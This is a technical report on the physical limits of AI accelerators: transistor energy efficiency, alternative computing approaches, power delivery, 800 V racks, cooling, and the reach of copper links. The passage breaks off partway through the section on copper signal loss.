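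Ho and colleagues convert the result to 16-bit numbers by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. They divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times, which they round to 50 to 1,000 in their summary. At this limit, a year of the world's primary energy consumption would power about 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

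Accelerators have recently become about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take ln(207)/ln(1.4), or about 16 years, from the H100's release in 2022. The one-standard-deviation range is about 11 to 21 years.

Newer accelerators have achieved some of this efficiency gain. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 W, or 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP/J. A further improvement of about 130 times remains possible, which would take 14 years at 40% a year. A complete GB200 NVL72 rack achieves only about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J, because its 120 kW also powers CPUs, switches and other equipment.

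### How far to trust the estimate

The lowest voltages in the model are not realistic for fast logic. At 0.1 V, even an ideal transistor with a swing of 60 mV carries at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. If a clock cycle lasts 20 gate delays and a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle, leakage then uses about four times as much energy as switching. At 0.2 V, leakage adds only about 9% to the switching energy, which fits the finding by Zhai and colleagues that total energy was lowest near that voltage.

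Ho and colleagues leave out leakage because they expect it to be negligible, but that expectation assumes both a 0.1 V supply and a leakage current of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ A per transistor. At that voltage, an ideal transistor with so little leakage would carry at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ A when on. It would take about five microseconds to deliver four electrons, which is thousands of times longer than a clock cycle.

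The model's middle values also imply about four electrons for each switch, since 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J at 0.24 V corresponds to a charge of 4.4 electrons. A gate in a current nanosheet transistor probably moves more than a hundred electrons, and with only four, random variation would be a serious problem.

Raising the minimum voltage to 0.2 V lowers the middle estimate by only about a third. The assumptions about wires affect it more. The middle estimate assumes that a wire is 49 nm long and has less than a third of today's capacitance per micrometre. But the gate pitch in imec's roadmap is still 39 nm in 2038, so if the average wire spans five gate pitches, it would be 195 nm long. Ho and colleagues themselves say that major reductions in capacitance look difficult.

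The table recalculates the limit under less optimistic assumptions. The last row uses today's capacitance, 195 nm wires, the highest value of Q_S and 0.5 V, which some researchers consider the practical minimum. All rows except the first use 300 switches per 4-bit operation.

| Assumptions | Limit at 16 bits (FLOP/J) | Compared with H100 | Compared with B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published simulation | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207× | 130× |
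| Middle of every range | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 415× | 260× |
| Middle of every range, but 0.5 V | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 160× | 100× |
| Roadmap wires at 0.5 V | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 14× | 9× |

In the last case, gains of 40% a year would reach the limit in the early 2030s. Designers could raise the limit by using fewer switches per operation. Cutting them from 300 to 30 would raise every figure calculated from the model tenfold, but designers would find it hard to come close to that while keeping the chip programmable.

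The conversion to 16 bits is uncertain in the other direction. A multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but adders, wires and memory traffic grow in proportion to the number of bits. The B200 performs about four times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per second, rather than the 16 times expected from square scaling. If energy grew in proportion to the number of bits, the limit at 16 bits would be four times higher than published. The 4-bit limit is about 520 times the B200's 4-bit performance of about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule.

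The model counts only short wires near the arithmetic, so it leaves out memory, which is a more serious omission. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the balance point of typical data-centre accelerators at about 300 operations per byte read from memory. At that ratio, HBM3e uses 0.09 pJ per operation. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the accelerator could not exceed 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, about eight times the H100's efficiency and five times the B200's. Training can reuse data more than this, and memory will improve. *RPU* proposes a smaller stack that would use 1.45 pJ per bit, though at 1.8 times the price per gigabyte. But to get near the published limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J with today's HBM, a chip would have to use each 16-bit number about 16,000 times just to bring the memory's energy use down to that of the arithmetic.

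A very efficient chip might also be too slow to be worth buying. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving its energy use by running it at half the speed would save $1,500 per chip, but the buyer would need twice as many chips to do the same work. This trade-off changes if a site cannot get more power.

Other published limits vary with what they include. Ho and colleagues cite three studies that put the minimum energy for an irreversible switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, excluding the wires. They also cite a 2005 prediction that technology of the time could reach about 10¹⁰ 64-bit operations per joule. The H100, made on a much newer process, performs nearly ten times as many per joule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is more pessimistic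 and describes conventional CMOS as "fast approaching practical limits".

A 200-fold improvement looks possible in principle but unlikely for a programmable accelerator with separate memory. A tenfold improvement over the B200 is easier to defend, and most further gains depend on much shorter wires, simpler circuits and less memory traffic.

### Computing without ordinary CMOS

Reversible computing tries to recover the energy stored in a circuit. An ordinary gate connects an empty capacitor straight to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV² as heat, whatever the resistance R. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time T much longer than RC, the current is CV/T and the loss is only

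I²RT = (RC/T)CV²

With T = 20RC, this is a tenth of the ordinary loss. The supply has to take the charge back, usually with a resonant circuit, and the logic must keep enough information to undo each step. This method, called adiabatic switching, could in principle go below Landauer's bound because nothing is erased. But it needs more transistors, each works more slowly, and leakage continues throughout. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovers some of the energy in an arithmetic circuit, which is still far from a complete accelerator.

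Analogue chips reduce the energy spent moving data by performing matrix multiplication where a neural network's parameters are stored. They store the parameters as the conductances of memory devices and apply the inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and a shared wire adds the currents. In 2023 IBM described a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such devices that reached 12.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. That is nine times the H100's 16-bit figure, but analogue results are noisy, and the B200 comes close to the IBM chip's efficiency with 4-bit numbers. Converting signals between digital and analogue form also takes energy, and training would require rewriting the devices constantly.

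Light can carry data without charging a wire, and optical circuits can multiply numbers by adjusting how much light passes through them. In 2025 Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format on about 80 W. At 0.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, it was less efficient than an H100, partly because electronics still had to store the data and convert the signals.

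Superconducting logic has the lowest measured switching energy. Its switches are Josephson junctions, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Researchers at Yokohama National University measured about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J per junction at 5 GHz in an adiabatic design, less than Landauer's bound at room temperature. This does not violate the bound, which is far lower at the 4.2 K where these circuits work. Removing a joule of heat at 4.2 K takes at least 70 joules of work, and small refrigerators need about 1,000, which raises the total to about 10⁻¹⁸ J per junction. That would still be a hundredth of what an efficient CMOS gate uses. In 2021 researchers at the same university described a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions and estimated that it used 80 times less energy than a comparable semiconductor chip, including cooling. However, the junctions are hundreds of times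 wider than a modern transistor's gate is long, and superconducting memory is far less dense than SRAM, so an accelerator would have to fetch most of its data from warmer memory outside the refrigerator.

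## Delivering power to the chips and removing the heat

All the energy an accelerator uses has to reach its transistors as electric current and leave as heat. A lower supply voltage saves energy inside the chip but makes power delivery harder, because delivering the same power requires more current. Packing more chips into each rack makes both power delivery and cooling harder.

### From the hall to the transistor

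A conductor with resistance R that carries a current I turns I²R of power into heat. Power is voltage times current, so delivering the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat in the same conductor. Data centres therefore keep the voltage high over as much of the path to the chip as they can, and lower it in steps along the way.

A transformer first lowers the site's supply to between 400 and 480 V of alternating current. A battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) covers short failures. In each rack, power supply units convert the alternating current to direct current at 48 to 54 V. They usually do so in two stages, with about 400 V of direct current in between (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026, *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*). A thick copper conductor called a busbar carries the current to the trays,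 where voltage regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to 12 V and then to less than 1 V.

The table shows the power at each stage of delivery to one accelerator whose circuits use 1,000 W at 0.8 V. The calculation assumes efficiencies of 99% for the transformer, 96% for the UPS, 97% for the rack's power supply and 88% for the regulators, and a resistance of 0.1 milliohms between the regulators and the transistors. It also assumes the whole chip runs at one voltage, although memory and data links use different voltages.

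| Point in the chain | Voltage | Current per chip | Power lost before the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site supply | 35,000 V AC | 0.024 A | 14 W in the transformer |
| Hall supply | 480 V AC | 1.7 A | 56 W in the UPS |
| Rack input | 480 V AC | 1.6 A | 41 W in the power supply |
| Rack busbar | 54 V DC | 24 A | 158 W in the regulators |
| Regulator output | 0.925 V DC | 1,250 A | 156 W in the board and package |
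| Transistors | 0.8 V DC | 1,250 A | |

The current at the chip is 1,000 W / 0.8 V, or 1,250 A, and the last loss, across a resistance of 0.0001 ohms, is 1,250² × 0.0001, or 156 W. The same resistance lowers the voltage by 0.125 V, so the regulators must supply 0.925 V. The site supplies 1,425 W to deliver 1,000 W, and about three quarters of the loss occurs in the last few centimetres. Zahner and colleagues cite projections of 2,000 A and more per processor by 2028. At 2,000 A, the same resistance would waste 400 W.

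Published estimates are similar or worse. Krishnakumar, Popryho and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Design Framework for Vertical Power Delivery in High-Performance Computing*, put the efficiency of existing systems below 70% from the computing platform's input to the chip. They define efficiency as the chips' TDP divided by the platform's input power, and one of their examples is a complete Nvidia server, so this figure probably counts the power for the server's fans and ordinary processors as a loss. They also say that wiring in the package can waste up to about 40% of the chip's power.

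The regulators are hard to improve. The usual type, a buck converter, connects its output to the input for part of each switching cycle and to ground for the rest, and an inductor and capacitors smooth out the pulses. The output voltage equals the input voltage times the fraction of the cycle for which the input is connected. To convert 12 V to 0.8 V, the input is connected for 6.7% of the cycle. To convert 48 V directly to 0.8 V, it is connected for only 1.7%, or 17 nanoseconds of each cycle at 1 MHz. Such short, intense pulses increase the losses, so most systems convert in two stages.

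Newer circuits divide the voltage with capacitors first and do the whole conversion in one stage. Zahner and colleagues collected 22 designs reported between 2020 and 2025, most of them converting 48 V to 1 V. The best were 95% efficient at their ideal load, but most were between 84% and 89% efficient at full load.

### Voltage droop

When an idle accelerator starts work, its current can rise by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more. Every conductor has some inductance L, which opposes changes in current, and the voltage lost across it is

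ΔV = L · di/dt

When the current changes at 2,000 A/µs, an inductance of 20 picohenries causes a voltage drop of 40 mV, which is 5% of a 0.8 V supply. A one-centimetre wire has an inductance of about 10 nanohenries, 500 times as much, so the current has to enter the chip through thousands of parallel connections.

Engineers call the resulting dip voltage droop. It slows the transistors, and a circuit that takes longer than its clock cycle gives a wrong result. Designers usually let the voltage stray 5 to 10% from its nominal value. Dividing the allowed droop by the largest sudden change in current gives the target impedance:

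Z = ΔV/ΔI

Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current at a given frequency, and it includes the effects of inductance and capacitance as well as resistance. If the voltage can droop by at most 40 mV when the current steps by 1,000 A, the target impedance is 40 microohms, less than half the resistance of the path in the table. A regulator can measure the voltage at the chip and correct slow changes, but the supply's impedance should stay below the target up to several hundred megahertz, where no regulator on the board can respond in time.

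Decoupling capacitors store charge close to the chip and supply current when demand changes faster than the regulators can react. If the regulators take a microsecond to react, supplying an extra 1,000 A for that long takes a millicoulomb of charge. Limiting the voltage drop to 40 mV then requires 25,000 microfarads, or 250 of the largest ceramic capacitors that Zahner and colleagues list. Real regulators have many phases that switch in turn and can react sooner, but the capacitors still fill much of the board around an accelerator.

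Above about 10 MHz, capacitors on the board no longer help, because too much inductance separates them from the chip. Smaller capacitors in the package and the silicon take over. Each group of capacitors also forms a resonant circuit with the inductance next to it, at a frequency of

f = 1/(2π√(LC))

A package inductance of 5 picohenries and an on-die capacitance of 1 microfarad resonate at about 71 MHz. A typical supply has three such resonances, and its impedance peaks at each one. A sudden load therefore causes three voltage droops of different speeds, which can overlap and push the voltage below its limit.

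Designers allow for droop by setting the supply voltage higher than the transistors would otherwise need. A 5% margin raises switching power by about 10%, even when the load is steady.

### Power from the back of the wafer

In a conventional chip, current passes through more than a dozen layers of wiring to reach the transistors, and the layers closest to the transistors are the thinnest and most resistive. Backside power delivery avoids these layers. Manufacturers build the transistors and signal wires as usual, bond the wafer face down to a second wafer for support, and grind away almost all the silicon behind the transistors. They then build thick power wires on the exposed side.

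Intel first tested the method on an otherwise conventional FinFET process. *Intel PowerVia Technology* (2023) reports over 30% less droop and a 6% higher clock frequency than in a similar processor core with frontside power. Intel has since put the method into production on its 18A node. In Intel Foundry's *VLSI 2026*, peak droop is under 10 mV on 18A and over 90 mV on Intel 3, an older node with frontside power. The two nodes also have different transistors, so the wiring may not account for the whole difference. Intel reports an improvement of 5 to 6% in frequency or up to 15% in power over comparable frontside technology, and circuit blocks are about 11% smaller because the signal wires have more room.

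These figures come from the manufacturer, but the power saving is plausible. If transistors need 0.8 V, allowing for a droop of 10 mV instead of 90 mV lowers the supply from 0.89 V to 0.81 V, which cuts switching power by 17%. But chipmakers can make this gain only once, because the next node already has its power wires on the back.

### Regulators under the chip and inside the package

Backside wiring does not reduce the resistance of the circuit board. *Vertical Power Delivery for Emerging Packaging and Integration Platforms* (2023) describes carrying power across the board at a high voltage and converting it to a lower voltage directly underneath the chip. The large current then travels a few millimetres upwards instead of several centimetres across the board.

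Zahner and colleagues cite up to 19-fold reductions in path resistance, to between 5 and 7 microohms. For the 1,250 A chip, the loss would fall from 156 W to about 10 W. Vertical delivery helps less with droop. In their own simulations, moving a regulator from 50 mm away to directly below the die nearly halved the loop inductance and reduced the lowest-frequency of the three resonant peaks. At higher frequencies, the impedance still depended on the capacitors and the position of the board's power layers.

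The regulators also need to be smaller. One proposed target is a current density of 1 A/mm² at a height below 5 mm, and none of the 22 designs meets it. The densest reached 0.71 A/mm² but was 8.4 mm tall, while designs under 3 mm reached 0.3 to 0.5 A/mm². At 0.5 A/mm², regulators supplying 1,250 A would cover 2,500 mm², about three times the area of the largest possible die. The regulators also displace capacitors that used to sit under the chip, and they give off heat on the side of the board that most cooling systems don't reach. Manufacturers still sell modules for vertical delivery, and Zahner and colleagues mention products rated at 1,000 A and 2,600 A.

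Chip designers can also bring a higher voltage into the package and convert it there. A switched-capacitor converter charges several capacitors in series and then connects them in parallel, which divides the voltage by a fixed ratio. A test chip made at 16 nm converted 3 V to 1 V with an efficiency of 90.6%. If such converters supplied the example accelerator, about 370 A would enter the package at 3 V. The 0.1-milliohm path would waste 14 W and the converters 104 W, for a total of 118 W, only a quarter less than the original 156 W. However, the conversion on the board would be easier, because the regulators there would only have to reduce the voltage to 3 V.

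This test chip delivers up to 7 A from 1.23 mm² of silicon. Supplying 1,250 A would take about 180 copies with a total area of 220 mm², a quarter of a full-size die. Zahner and colleagues warn that regulators built into the die exceed 10 W/mm², more than any common cooling method can handle. That figure is probably the power they convert, not the heat they produce, since the test chip would release only about 0.6 W/mm² at its peak current density.

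Krishnakumar and colleagues propose embedding tens to hundreds of small regulators in layers of the package under the chip. If one fails, the others can carry its share of the current. In their model, 84% of the platform's power reaches the chip when the regulators occupy 54% of the area beneath it, and 87.6% when they occupy 75%. But nobody has shown how to manufacture several stacked layers containing both switches and passive components. The switches cause more than 70% of the conversion losses and can exceed 100 °C, so the package would need its own cooling channels.

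### How much power a rack draws

TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) puts the power of Nvidia's GB300 rack, the successor to the 120 kW GB200, at about 150 kW, and that of the VR200, the first rack of the Vera Rubin generation, at 225 kW. The GB300 accounts for most of Nvidia's rack shipments in 2026, and the VR200 should overtake it in 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026).

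Reported power per rack for the next generation, Rubin Ultra, ranges from 450 kW to about 660 kW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first announced 600 kW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. In 2026 TrendForce estimated about 660 kW, and SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* gives the same number. TrendForce also cites a Commercial Times report of 450 kW. Nvidia has since redesigned the rack, known as Kyber. Lockwood, who described the new version after Nvidia's 2026 conference, notes that the company did not restate the power. Kyber has also reportedly been delayed (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), so the design may change again.

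TrendForce also mentions 1.2 to 1.3 MW, but for unnamed "next-generation air-cooled systems", not Rubin Ultra. The Commercial Times report forecasts 600 kW to 1 MW for Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra.

The table converts these figures to busbar current at the present voltage of about 54 V and at 800 V, which Nvidia and others want to use instead.

| Rack | Power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
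|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 120 kW | 2,200 A | 150 A |
| GB300 | 150 kW | 2,800 A | 190 A |
| VR200 | 225 kW | 4,200 A | 280 A |
| Rubin Ultra, lowest figure | 450 kW | 8,300 A | 560 A |
| Rubin Ultra, as first announced | 600 kW | 11,100 A | 750 A |
| Rubin Ultra, TrendForce estimate | 660 kW | 12,200 A | 825 A |
| A 1 MW rack | 1,000 kW | 18,500 A | 1,250 A |

### From 54 V to 800 V

Delivering the same power at 54 V takes about 15 times as much current as at 800 V, so the same conductor loses about 220 times as much power. In practice, builders would use much thinner conductors at 800 V and mostly save copper and space. XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that power supplies already took up eight of the 42 slots in a GB200 rack, and that the rack's busbars heated up under load. Nvidia calculates that a 1 MW rack at 54 V would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar and up to 64 slots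 of power supplies, more slots than the whole rack has.

Supplying racks at 800 V moves the conversion from alternating current out of the computing rack. The voltage still has to drop below 1 V near the chip, so the tray needs an additional converter or one with a much higher step-down ratio. Zahner and colleagues cite a design that goes from 800 V to 12.5 V in a single step. It saves about 1% of the power and 26% of the area compared with converting via 48 V.

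Estimates of the total energy saving vary widely. Zahner and colleagues cite Nvidia's claim of an efficiency gain of up to 5%. Nvidia describes conventional systems as less than 90% efficient in some cases. Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026) takes its title from a model by Enverus, an energy research company. It describes the two figures as the share of grid power that reaches the processors before and after the change. The higher figure can't include the final conversion to the chip's voltage, because most of the regulators described above lose more than 10% at full load. Nvidia's 5% is therefore a safer estimate, and it comes from a company that wants to sell the new system.

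High-voltage direct current is also more dangerous. Alternating current passes through zero a hundred or more times a second, which helps put out an electric arc, but an arc in a direct-current circuit can keep burning. The specification that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are developing requires arc detection, continuous insulation monitoring, and connectors that cannot be unplugged under load, as described in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*.

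Nvidia plans to introduce 800 V in stages. The first stage, which was due in the third quarter of 2026 as an option for Vera Rubin, is a separate power rack beside the computing racks. It converts the existing alternating current, so operators don't have to rewire the building. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* gives 2027 as the date for a larger unit that supplies up to 2 MW to a row of racks. From 2029, solid-state transformers could convert the site's medium-voltage supply directly. These use fast electronic switches and much smaller magnetic parts than an ordinary transformer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026) reports that SolarEdge has such a converter running under load in its laboratory, with a claimed efficiency above 99% for its transformer cell.

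So far 800 V is rare in working data centres. The Chinese company Envision says that an 800 V installation at its campus in Ulanqab is carrying AI workloads. Udinmwen (2026), in *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck*, describes it as the first in commercial operation. But EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that Envision was still completing the first phase of the campus. TrendForce does not expect widespread use until 2028.

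### The path of the heat

Heat crosses the layers between the transistors and the coolant much as current crosses resistors in series. Each layer has a thermal resistance, and the temperature difference across it is

ΔT = P · t/(kA)

where P is the power, t the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Where a surface meets moving air or liquid, t/k becomes 1/h, and the heat-transfer coefficient h depends on the fluid and its speed.

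The table applies this to a 1,000 W accelerator with 1,600 mm² of silicon, the area of about two full-size dies. Most of the air-cooling values come from the package model in *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power* (Chen, Di Todaro and colleagues, 2025). The liquid-cooled version uses a cold plate (a metal block with coolant channels inside) with an assumed thermal resistance of 0.02 °C per watt.

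| Layer | Rise with air cooling | Rise with a cold plate |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, 0.7 mm thick | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| Thermal paste or metal, 0.25 mm | 5 °C | 5 °C |
| Copper heat spreader, 5 mm | 8 °C | none |
| Heat sink or cold plate, to the coolant | 41 °C | 20 °C |
| Total above the coolant | 57 °C | 28 °C |

Real temperatures are higher because heat also has to spread sideways to the edges of a large heat sink, and some circuits run much hotter than the average. Processors usually slow themselves down at a junction temperature of about 100 °C. A cooler chip also saves some power, because leakage rises with temperature.

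### Where air cooling stops

Zahner and colleagues put the limit of air cooling at about 1.5 W per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 W and has a die of 814 mm², so its average power density is below 0.9 W/mm² even if the main die uses all the power. Air-cooled H100 servers are common, although their tall heat sinks take up a lot of space. The National Research Council's 2011 practical limit of 130 W therefore applied to the processors and heat sinks of the time.

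Air cooling fails sooner at the rack level. Air that warms by 20 °C carries away about 24 kJ per cubic metre, so a 120 kW rack needs 5 cubic metres of air per second. This air would pass through the front of an ordinary rack, about 1.2 m², at 4 metres per second. A 600 kW rack needs 25 cubic metres per second, which would move at 21 metres per second, the speed of a gale. At 1.25 MW the air would move at hurricane speed, so the "air-cooled" megawatt systems that TrendForce mentions are very unlikely to be single racks.

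Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as air per unit of volume. If the water warms by 10 °C, 14 litres per second are enough to cool a 600 kW rack. The coolant in the rack passes its heat through a heat exchanger to a separate water circuit, and outdoor coolers release that heat to the air. Each transfer needs a temperature difference, so the water has to be warmer than the outside air unless it is cooled by a chiller, which is a large refrigerator. A chiller typically uses one unit of electricity for every four to six units of heat it moves.

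Good cold plates can make chillers unnecessary in many climates. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks can run on water at 45 °C. With the 28 °C rise in the table, the silicon of a 1,000 W chip would average 73 °C, and the water would still be warm enough to lose heat to the outside air on a hot day.

Microfluidic cooling brings the liquid even closer to the transistors, through channels etched into the silicon itself. For smooth flow in a narrow channel of width D, the heat-transfer coefficient is roughly

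h ≈ 4k/D

where k is the thermal conductivity of the liquid. For water this gives 2,400 W/m²·K in a channel 1 mm wide and 24,000 in one 0.1 mm wide. The walls between the channels add surface area as well. However, pushing water at the same speed through a channel a tenth as wide takes a hundred times the pressure per unit of length, and small particles can block it.

Zahner and colleagues give a limit of about 7.9 W/mm² for microchannels, five times their figure for air. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford demonstrated this heat flux in 1981, with the silicon 71 °C hotter than the incoming water. In 2025 Microsoft reported laboratory tests in which etched channels removed heat up to three times as effectively as cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. The physics has been clear for decades, but manufacturers still have to show that they can etch, seal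 and connect the channels cheaply, and that the chips won't leak over years of use.

### Hotspots in thin and stacked chips

Backside power delivery removes most of the silicon that would otherwise spread heat away from busy circuits. A hotspot 0.1 mm across that produces 10 W/mm² warms a thick piece of silicon by only about 4 °C, because the heat spreads in all directions. If the same flux had to go straight through 5 µm of wiring and insulation with a conductivity of 1.2 W/m·K, the temperature would rise by another 42 °C. Some heat always spreads sideways, so 42 °C is an upper bound.

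Chen and colleagues, mostly at imec, cite an earlier study in which hotspots were up to 14 °C hotter with backside than with frontside power. They simulated a processor with cache memory stacked on its logic die. With power spread evenly over each core, the backside version was cooler because the heat crossed one fewer layer of wiring. It was hotter than the frontside version when they used a realistic power map with details down to 5 µm. Designers who rely on average power could therefore choose the wrong layout. Intel Foundry reports that new materials and better design tools lower the thermal resistance of its 18A-P process by 20 to 40%, which would offset part of the temperature increase.

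Stacking memory on a GPU would shorten the path that uses most of the energy in a memory read, but the GPU's heat would have to leave through the memory. Imec (2025) simulated four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with twelve memory dies, on top of a GPU. The GPU reached 140.7 °C during AI training, compared with about 69 °C when the memory sat beside it under the same cooling.

The researchers brought the peak temperature down to 70.8 °C by removing the base die under each memory stack, merging memory dies, cooling the package from both sides and lowering the GPU's clock frequency. TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* reports that halving the frequency slowed training by 28%. imec argues that the stack could still do more work per unit of package area, which is useful if space is scarce. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete package.

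### Physical limits and supply limits

GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack use 1,000 W each, which is 60% of the rack's 120 kW. If such racks are typical, about two thirds of a site's power goes to the racks, and the rest goes to cooling, power conversion and other equipment. Halving the energy that GPUs use would cut the site's total by only about 20% if nothing else changed. Better regulators and warmer cooling water can therefore increase the computing capacity of a site with a fixed grid connection, even with the same chips.

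Some of the limits on power delivery and cooling are physical. Copper paths always have resistance and inductance, and air cannot carry 600 kW out of an ordinary rack. But these limits depend on distance, voltage and coolant, all of which builders can change. Liquid cooling and 800 V supply cost money to introduce, though Enverus estimates that 800 V distribution would reduce spending on electrical equipment by 13%. In the first example, 30% of the power is lost between the site's supply and the transistors. Eliminating this loss completely would give the chips 1.4 times as much power, and no further improvement in delivery could add to that.

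Shortages of ordinary electrical equipment can delay a new site more than any of this. According to TrendForce, the average wait for a large power transformer in mid-2025 was about two and a half years, and four to five years for the highest voltages, roughly twice as long as in 2020. Some new data centres in the United States must wait more than five years for a grid connection, mainly because transmission lines lack capacity.

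Builders could also avoid much of the difficulty inside the hall by spreading the same chips over more racks. Five 120 kW racks need no new voltage, and their cooling can be much simpler than that of one 600 kW rack. Builders choose the dense rack because the copper cables that connect the chips work only over very short distances.

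## Electrical interference and the reach of copper links

A pair of copper wires can carry more than 200 gigabits per second between two accelerators, but only for a metre or two. Beyond that, the signal is too weak and distorted for the receiver to decode. People often call this interference, a word they also use for electrical noise from power converters and radio waves from equipment. Of the three problems, only the short reach of copper links has much influence on how builders lay out a cluster.

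### Different problems with one name

Signal integrity describes how intact a signal is when it reaches the receiver. On the way, the signal weakens, spreads out in time and reflects from joints in the wiring. It also picks up crosstalk, unwanted coupling from a neighbouring conductor.

Power converters make noise because they switch large voltages on and off quickly. If an 800 V converter switches in 10 nanoseconds, its voltage changes by 80 V per nanosecond, which drives 80 milliamperes through a stray capacitance of 1 picofarad. Converters also leave a small ripple on their output, which can disturb the timing of data links. Suppose a clock signal takes 100 picoseconds to pass through a chain of circuits whose delay changes in proportion to the supply voltage. A 1% ripple shifts the clock by 1 picosecond, a ninth of the time the fastest links allow for each symbol.

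Designers deal with converter noise by giving the timing circuits their own filtered supply, and receivers can follow timing shifts slower than a few megahertz. The work is difficult, but it takes place on the board and in the package and does not determine how far apart the racks can stand. Converter noise is a separate problem from voltage droop and from the harmonics that converters send into the public grid.

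Radiated emissions occur because any conductor with a changing current acts as an antenna. Governments limit them mainly to protect radio reception.

### What the emission rules require

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits radiated emissions from commercial equipment to 210 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres, for frequencies between 216 and 960 MHz. The international standard CISPR 32 has a similar limit. Its companion standard on immunity, CISPR 35, requires equipment to keep working in a field of 3 volts per metre, about 14,000 times the FCC limit.

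If a thousand machines 10 metres away each emitted the permitted maximum, their fields would add up at random, so the total would be about √1000, or 32, times the field of one machine. That total, 7 millivolts per metre, is about 1/450 of the level the equipment has to withstand.

Neighbouring trays are much closer than 10 metres, and fields near a source are stronger and harder to predict. CISPR 32 also stops at 6 GHz and the American rules at 40 GHz, while a modern link has significant energy up to 56 GHz. A dense rack that passes the tests may therefore still have internal interference.

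Thin metal foil blocks a 56 GHz field almost completely, so the field escapes through gaps. A slot radiates well when it is half a wavelength long, which is 15 cm at 1 GHz but only 2.7 mm at 56 GHz. Ventilation holes can easily be that large, so openings that improve air cooling can weaken the shielding. Liquid-cooled trays can have fewer holes.

Claims that interference disrupts AI racks come largely from companies that sell shielded cable. Guttadauro, writing for the cable maker L-com in *EMI Mitigation for 100kW Racks*, says such racks generate "extreme EMI that disrupts Ethernet performance" but gives no field strengths or error rates. The article is about 10-gigabit Ethernet over ordinary network cable, which operators use for jobs such as managing servers. Accelerators exchange data over individually shielded copper pairs or optical fibre, and fibre doesn't pick up electrical interference.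 Shielded cable is a cheap precaution for the management network, but this evidence doesn't show that interference limits how densely builders can pack accelerators.

Independent measurements of electrical interference in dense racks are scarce. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides the best evidence on what interrupts a large cluster. It lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Network switches and cables account for 35 of them. The paper has no category for interference, which may have contributed to some of the 35, but failures of GPUs and their memory were far more common. Those servers were less dense than today's racks, so interference could still be a problem in a 120 kW rack.

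The accelerator start-up Groq never brought its second chip to market because the links between chips could not reach their advertised 112 gigabits per second, according to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026).

### One lane at 224 gigabits per second

Chips send data to each other through a circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser). It turns the chip's data into a very fast serial stream and sends it along a lane, which in copper is a pair of wires. One wire carries the signal and the other its inverse. The receiver reads the difference between them, so a disturbance that affects both wires equally cancels out.

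At 224 gigabits per second, the transmitter uses four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits and the lane carries 112 billion symbols per second. Each symbol lasts 8.9 picoseconds. The signal moves about 2 mm along a cable in that time, so a one-metre cable holds more than 500 symbols at once.

The fastest pattern alternates between high and low with every symbol. Two symbols make one full cycle, so this pattern is a wave at 56 GHz, the Nyquist frequency. With only two levels, the same data rate would need 112 GHz. But with four levels, neighbouring levels are only a third as far apart, so less noise can cause an error.

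High frequencies fade quickly in copper because alternating current flows only near the surface of a conductor. Engineers call this the skin effect, and the depth of the layer is

δ = √(ρ/(πfμ))

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, f the frequency and μ the metal's magnetic permeability. For copper at 56 GHz, δ is 0.28 micrometres. A pair of wires 0.4 mm thick has a resistance of 0.27 ohms per metre for direct current but nearly 100 ohms per metre at 56 GHz.

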